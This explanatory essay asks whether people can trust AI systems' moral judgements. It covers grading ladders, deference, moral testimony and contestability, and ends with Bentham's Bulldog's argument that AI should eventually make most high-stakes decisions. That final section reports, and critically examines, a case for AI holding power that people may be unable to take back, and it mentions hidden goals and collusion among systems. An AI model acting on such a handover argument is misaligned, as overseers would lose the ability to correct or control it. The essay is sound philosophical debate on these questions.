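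*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to test whether models meet structural conditions for moral competence instead of comparing them with people. A model then wouldn't score lower for disagreeing with people who are wrong, but Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine might pass.

"Competence" also has a stronger sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and which current models lack according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Even someone who only wants good advice should care whether a model is responding to moral reasons or only to features that have accompanied them in every case so far. If it is responding only to those features, its good record gives little reason to trust it in the first case where one is present without the other.

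## Trusting moral answers that people cannot check

Suppose a machine has given sensible moral advice for years and passed every test people could devise. Then a government asks it how to spend public money, and it answers that relieving the suffering of wild animals matters more than building schools. The answer may be right and nearly everyone may have missed it, or the machine's reasoning may be faulty. People who reason less well than the machine can't easily tell which, because either way they see a confident answer that seems wrong to them.

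Nobody has a list of correct moral answers that all sides accept, so people can't check a machine's moral answers the way they can check a chess program's moves. If the program makes a move no grandmaster understands and goes on to win, they can see that the move was good. Researchers could train a system only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it condemned slavery, but they would be scoring it by present-day moral views, and a better reasoner might disagree with some of those too.

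The philosopher Sarah McGrath raises the same problem about people. According to Bio(un)ethical's podcast interview *Are there moral experts?*, she thinks moral expertise is no more suspect in principle than other expertise, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify. The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains that she therefore thinks we should treat everyone as an *epistemic peer* on moral questions, meaning someone as clever and well informed as we are. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman replies that people who favour gender equality or marriage equality now have reason to think their opponents are more likely to be mistaken. That may be right, but recognising that someone reasons worse than you is probably easier than recognising that a machine reasons better.

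### Machines that grade better machines

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog looks for ways around this problem. He points out that people already know many things that nobody can verify, such as that stars too far away for us ever to see still exist. We learned such things even though evolution selected our ancestors for having children, not for philosophy. He expects developers who deliberately aim at philosophical ability to do better than evolution did.

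He puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This is a personal estimate, not based on a calculation, and he doesn't predict when it might happen. He thinks AI systems would probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if the systems never found them.

One of his proposals is a ladder:

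1. Philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the systems, until some are slightly better at philosophy than the philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, and developers improve that generation in the same way.
4. Each new generation grades the one after it.

The ladder depends on people, and then machines, being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. This is often possible. Many students who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can tell that the books are very good. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this ability might fail at some level, though he would find it surprising if it failed abruptly. He also admits that better reasoning might not lead to a single answer, because an ideal Kantian might be no worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian.

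Small errors could also build up. Suppose each round of grading has a 10% chance of rewarding arguments that are persuasive but unsound. If the rounds are independent, the chance that ten in a row avoid this error is about 35%. A bad round might also make later ones worse, since a system that has learned to reward unsound arguments will train its successors to produce them. Later graders could catch some of these mistakes, but nobody outside the chain of graders could tell whether they had.

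Grading the reasoning instead of the conclusion is also hard. Bentham's Bulldog allows that a conclusion can be wrong enough to show that the reasoning went wrong, for example if a system decided that the Earth was flat. But a correct conclusion can look just as absurd, as votes for women did to nearly everyone in 1800. Graders who never penalise a conclusion could reward an elegant defence of genocide, but penalising conclusions that look absurd could train the system to avoid its best discoveries.

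### Choosing a reasoner by its record in science

Bentham's Bulldog thinks another proposal, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different *epistemic constitutions*, or rules for forming beliefs. One system's rules might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another's might favor simple general theories. Researchers would compare the systems on questions whose answers people can check, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the systems that did best the moral questions, and trust the answers.

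This would catch faults that affect thinking on any subject. Someone who hardly distinguishes between 2,000 deaths and 200,000, or who believes what suits them, will make bad forecasts as well as bad moral judgements. Removing such faults would be a real improvement.

But the rules that work best in science may not work best in ethics, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges. People's intuitions about physics are often wrong. Many expect a heavy stone to fall much faster than a light one. A system that learned to override intuitions whenever a simple theory contradicted them might do very well in physics. In ethics, it might adopt the simple theory that only total pleasure matters, and dismiss the intuition that you shouldn't kill a healthy visitor to give his organs to five patients. A utilitarian might welcome that result, but the system's physics scores wouldn't show that she was right.

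Two systems could also have the same scores but different moral starting points. One might treat the suffering of fish as morally important and the other might not, even if both gave the same answers to every factual question about fish biology and predicted every experiment equally well. Bentham's Bulldog says that if systems chosen in this way can't do good philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that a machine had the right answers. That may be true, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that anyone will ever be sure.

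### When the machines agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several methods and systems, then trusting the answers they agree on. If they were all finding the truth, they would agree, so agreement is some evidence that they are. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they are independent, as it did for Condorcet's judges.

Suppose five systems are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand. If the systems err independently, a unanimous verdict is right about 99.9% of the time. But if all five repeat what they learned from the same source, a unanimous verdict is right 80% of the time, the same as the answer of a single system.

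Real systems would fall somewhere in between. Developers train language models on much of the same text and shape their answers in similar ways. On the ladder, one generation might also grade all its successors. Bentham's Bulldog relies on this shared training when he answers the worry that a machine without feelings might not see that pain is bad. He replies that machines trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions. If they do, they will pick up many of the same ones, including mistaken ones, and their agreement that pain is bad will partly reflect our own view.

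Researchers could learn something about how independent two systems are by comparing their mistakes on questions with checkable answers. If the systems tend to get the same mathematical problems wrong in the same way, their agreement about ethics should count for less. Their agreement would count for more if they had very different rules of reasoning, or if they both rejected an assumption found in nearly all of their training text. But that text also includes work by dissenting philosophers, so even a shared judgement in favour of wild animals might come from the same few books.

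### Taking a moral claim on trust

Even if these methods worked and people had good reason to think a machine was reliable about ethics, many philosophers would still find it odd to believe something is wrong based only on the machine's answer. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but something seems to be missing if she believes that eating meat is wrong only because the friend told her so, without giving any reasons.

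Hills thinks the missing element is *moral understanding*. To understand why eating meat is wrong, if it is, you need to grasp the reasons well enough to follow someone else's explanation and give one in your own words. You also need to be able to work out the verdict from the reasons, and the reasons from the verdict, both in this case and in similar ones, such as keeping hens for their eggs. Being told that eating meat is wrong doesn't give you these abilities.

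Hills also connects understanding with acting well. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. Other philosophers emphasise character. Robert Howell argues that someone who takes it on trust that she should help the needy may have a true belief that is cut off from her feelings and her other moral beliefs.

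McGrath argues in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) that the oddity of relying on others for moral answers is a problem for moral realists. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better placed to discover them, and relying on those people should be no stranger than relying on a geographer.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that relying on other people's moral judgement is ordinary. In one of her cases, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, to pay more. They ask a friend they trust, partly because they know their own interests could bias them. Some people are also better than others at noticing unfairness, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples disturb us for other reasons. A man who phones a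 friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance, he ought to ask.

Hills accepts part of this. She says that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues that relying on testimony can fall short of the ideal without being bad. This seems right, since it is better to save the child immediately than to spend ten minutes first working out why you should.

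Another reply, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone who is no better placed than you are. If so, people should be less suspicious of it when they know that the adviser is much better placed than they are, but they would have trouble finding this out about a machine.

A machine would also usually give reasons, so people wouldn't have to accept its answers without explanation. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that listeners can gain understanding from testimony when they take part instead of merely deferring. A person who can follow a machine's argument about wild animals doesn't have to trust the machine, just as a student can check a proof she could never have discovered. The objection to deference applies fully only when the argument is too long or subtle for anyone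 to follow.

### How much weight to give the machine

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how far people should rely on a system that outperforms human experts. He is writing about fields such as medicine, not morality. On one view, *preemptionism*, the system's answer should replace a person's own reasons entirely. Suppose a system reads scans correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 85% of the time. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, her accuracy stays at 85%.

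Lange prefers to treat the system's answer as a strong reason to be weighed alongside her own. The doctor may know something about the patient that the system wasn't told. She should defer by default, but hold back or think again in any of these circumstances:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making mistakes;
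- an equally reliable person or system disagrees;
- she has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

For contested moral questions, at least one of these will nearly always apply. People can validate a system in hardly any area of morality, and some thoughtful person will disagree with almost any verdict. Lange thinks that few current systems meet his standards even in ordinary expert fields. So his account would usually allow someone to defer to a machine with a good record in biology about whether fish feel pain, but not about how much that pain matters compared with ours.

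The last condition is also easy to abuse. If a machine had told a slave owner to free the people he owned, he would have said that it didn't understand plantation life. Applying the condition honestly would have meant giving the machine the evidence he thought it had missed and asking again, as Lange recommends.

### Advice that strengthens or weakens judgement

In *On Computable Morality* (2011), Whitby stresses that whether a machine can give moral advice is a different question from whether it should. He adds that whether it should may depend on how engineers build it, since a system that follows explicit rules may be more predictable than other kinds of AI.

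Landes and colleagues care most about how the machine gives its advice. An *authority machine* tells a diner to order the vegan pizza, while an *inspiration machine* asks why she might choose it over the steak, or points out that her reasons contradict something she said earlier. They compare authority machines to satellite navigation, which gets drivers to their destination without teaching them the way. If the authority machine stops working, the diner is no better at moral decisions than before, and she may be worse from lack of practice. They also cite Iskra Fileva's argument that people who leave moral thinking to an authority are free-riding on everyone else's efforts to correct the community's mistakes.

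Losing the skill of moral judgement matters even to someone who only wants good decisions, because people who have stopped making moral judgements will be less able to notice the machine's mistakes. Their trust in it will therefore become harder to justify the longer they rely on it. But AI doesn't always weaken people's abilities. Landes and colleagues mention research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs play. However, Go players can test a new idea by seeing whether they win with it, which nobody can do with a new moral idea.

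An inspiration machine also avoids much of the problem of checking. You can learn from a question even if whoever asked it was joking or ignorant, because you work out the answer yourself. However, this limits you to what you can understand. The machine could help people discover that they had neglected wild animals, but it couldn't give them the benefit of an argument that no human could follow. It wouldn't be entirely safe either, because it could steer people by choosing which questions to ask, and some questions, such as "Are you sure you want the steak?", are effectively instructions.

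### Contesting the verdict

Even if a school's machine is nearly always right about expulsions, the boy it recommends expelling should be able to challenge it. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes five grounds for challenging a machine that makes moral decisions:

- *ethical*: the decision violates a sound moral principle;
- *epistemological*: the machine had false, missing, irrelevant or biased information;
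- *explainable*: it can't give an adequate explanation;
- *empirical*: its decisions don't work out in practice as intended;
- *evaluative*: people can't give it feedback, intervene or override it.

Several of these grounds are useful even when nobody can say what the right verdict is. The boy doesn't need to prove a theory of just punishment to show that the machine had no information about the bullying. The ethical ground is less helpful, because Aijaz allows a challenge based on any valid ethical theory, and almost every difficult decision violates some theory.

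Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important, and thinks a human decision must take precedence over the machine's. Giving people the final say can do harm, as in Moor's imagined case of passengers who cause deaths by interfering with computer-driven cars. In that case, people could discover the harm by counting road deaths. But when they can't measure a machine's moral performance, they have much less reason to give up the power to overrule it. Aijaz also admits that a right to contest decisions often comes too late to help. In war or emergency medicine there may be no time to use it, and a machine can make millions of small decisions before anyone has enough evidence to complain.

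### Handing over the decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, thinks people should eventually give up that power over most high-stakes decisions. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nearly every past society did terrible things that it considered acceptable, and ours is probably no exception.
2. AI systems could become wiser and more virtuous than people, and could make decisions much faster.
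3. If they only gave advice, people would ignore it whenever it was unwelcome enough.
4. So, once certain conditions are met, AI systems should make most of the important decisions themselves.

The stakes could be enormous if people or machines settle other planets. Some philosophers think that adding any life worth living makes the world better, while others think that adding a life does good only if it is better than some higher threshold. Filling the galaxy with people whose lives are barely worth living could be very good on the first theory and very bad on the second. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would get such questions right, or act on the answers if they did.

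He would first require strong evidence that the systems aren't secretly pursuing other goals. They should also have stable preferences, be excellent at philosophy, be far more intelligent than people, remain willing to change their values for good reasons, and have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company. Systems that meet these conditions should then pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is. If nothing is, they should act on a compromise between the views people would hold after reflection, weighting each view by its support.

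One alternative is to let people decide with a machine's advice. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The comparison assumes people know that the machine is much better at ethics than they are. People know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins. If a machine ran a company, the results would provide some evidence too, but good profits and contented staff wouldn't show whether the machine gives wild animals the right moral weight.

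Premise 3 makes the difficulty worse. Handing over decisions does the most good when the machine is right and people remain unconvinced, but to them this case may look the same as one where the machine is wrong and their refusal prevents harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on methods like the ladder and Shulman's comparison working well enough to tell the two cases apart beforehand.

A mistake could also be permanent. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that handing over power would lock in the machine's values. He replies that people have locked in harmful institutions too, and that values will drift over long periods whoever is in charge. He wants systems that keep reflecting, and a legal process by which people could take power back if the handover came too early, though this process would help only if the machines continued to obey it. He also suggests that people could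 keep control of the solar system and leave decisions about the rest of the universe to AI. People who keep power can still hand it over later, but they may have no way to take it back from far more capable machines. Delay has risks too, especially if people would use the time to do something irreversible themselves, but the difficulty of reversing a handover is a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

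Power could also go to whoever controls the machines. A company or government might build a system that served its own interests and present it as a wise moral judge. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project to build the systems, or a rule that the leading companies' systems must all agree on a plan before anyone carries it out, with outside investigators to check for collusion. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to take over, but it would do less to counter a bias that all the companies shared, such as a preference for arrangements that kept AI companies powerful. Whoever decided which systems took part and whether they had met the conditions would also already have much of the power.
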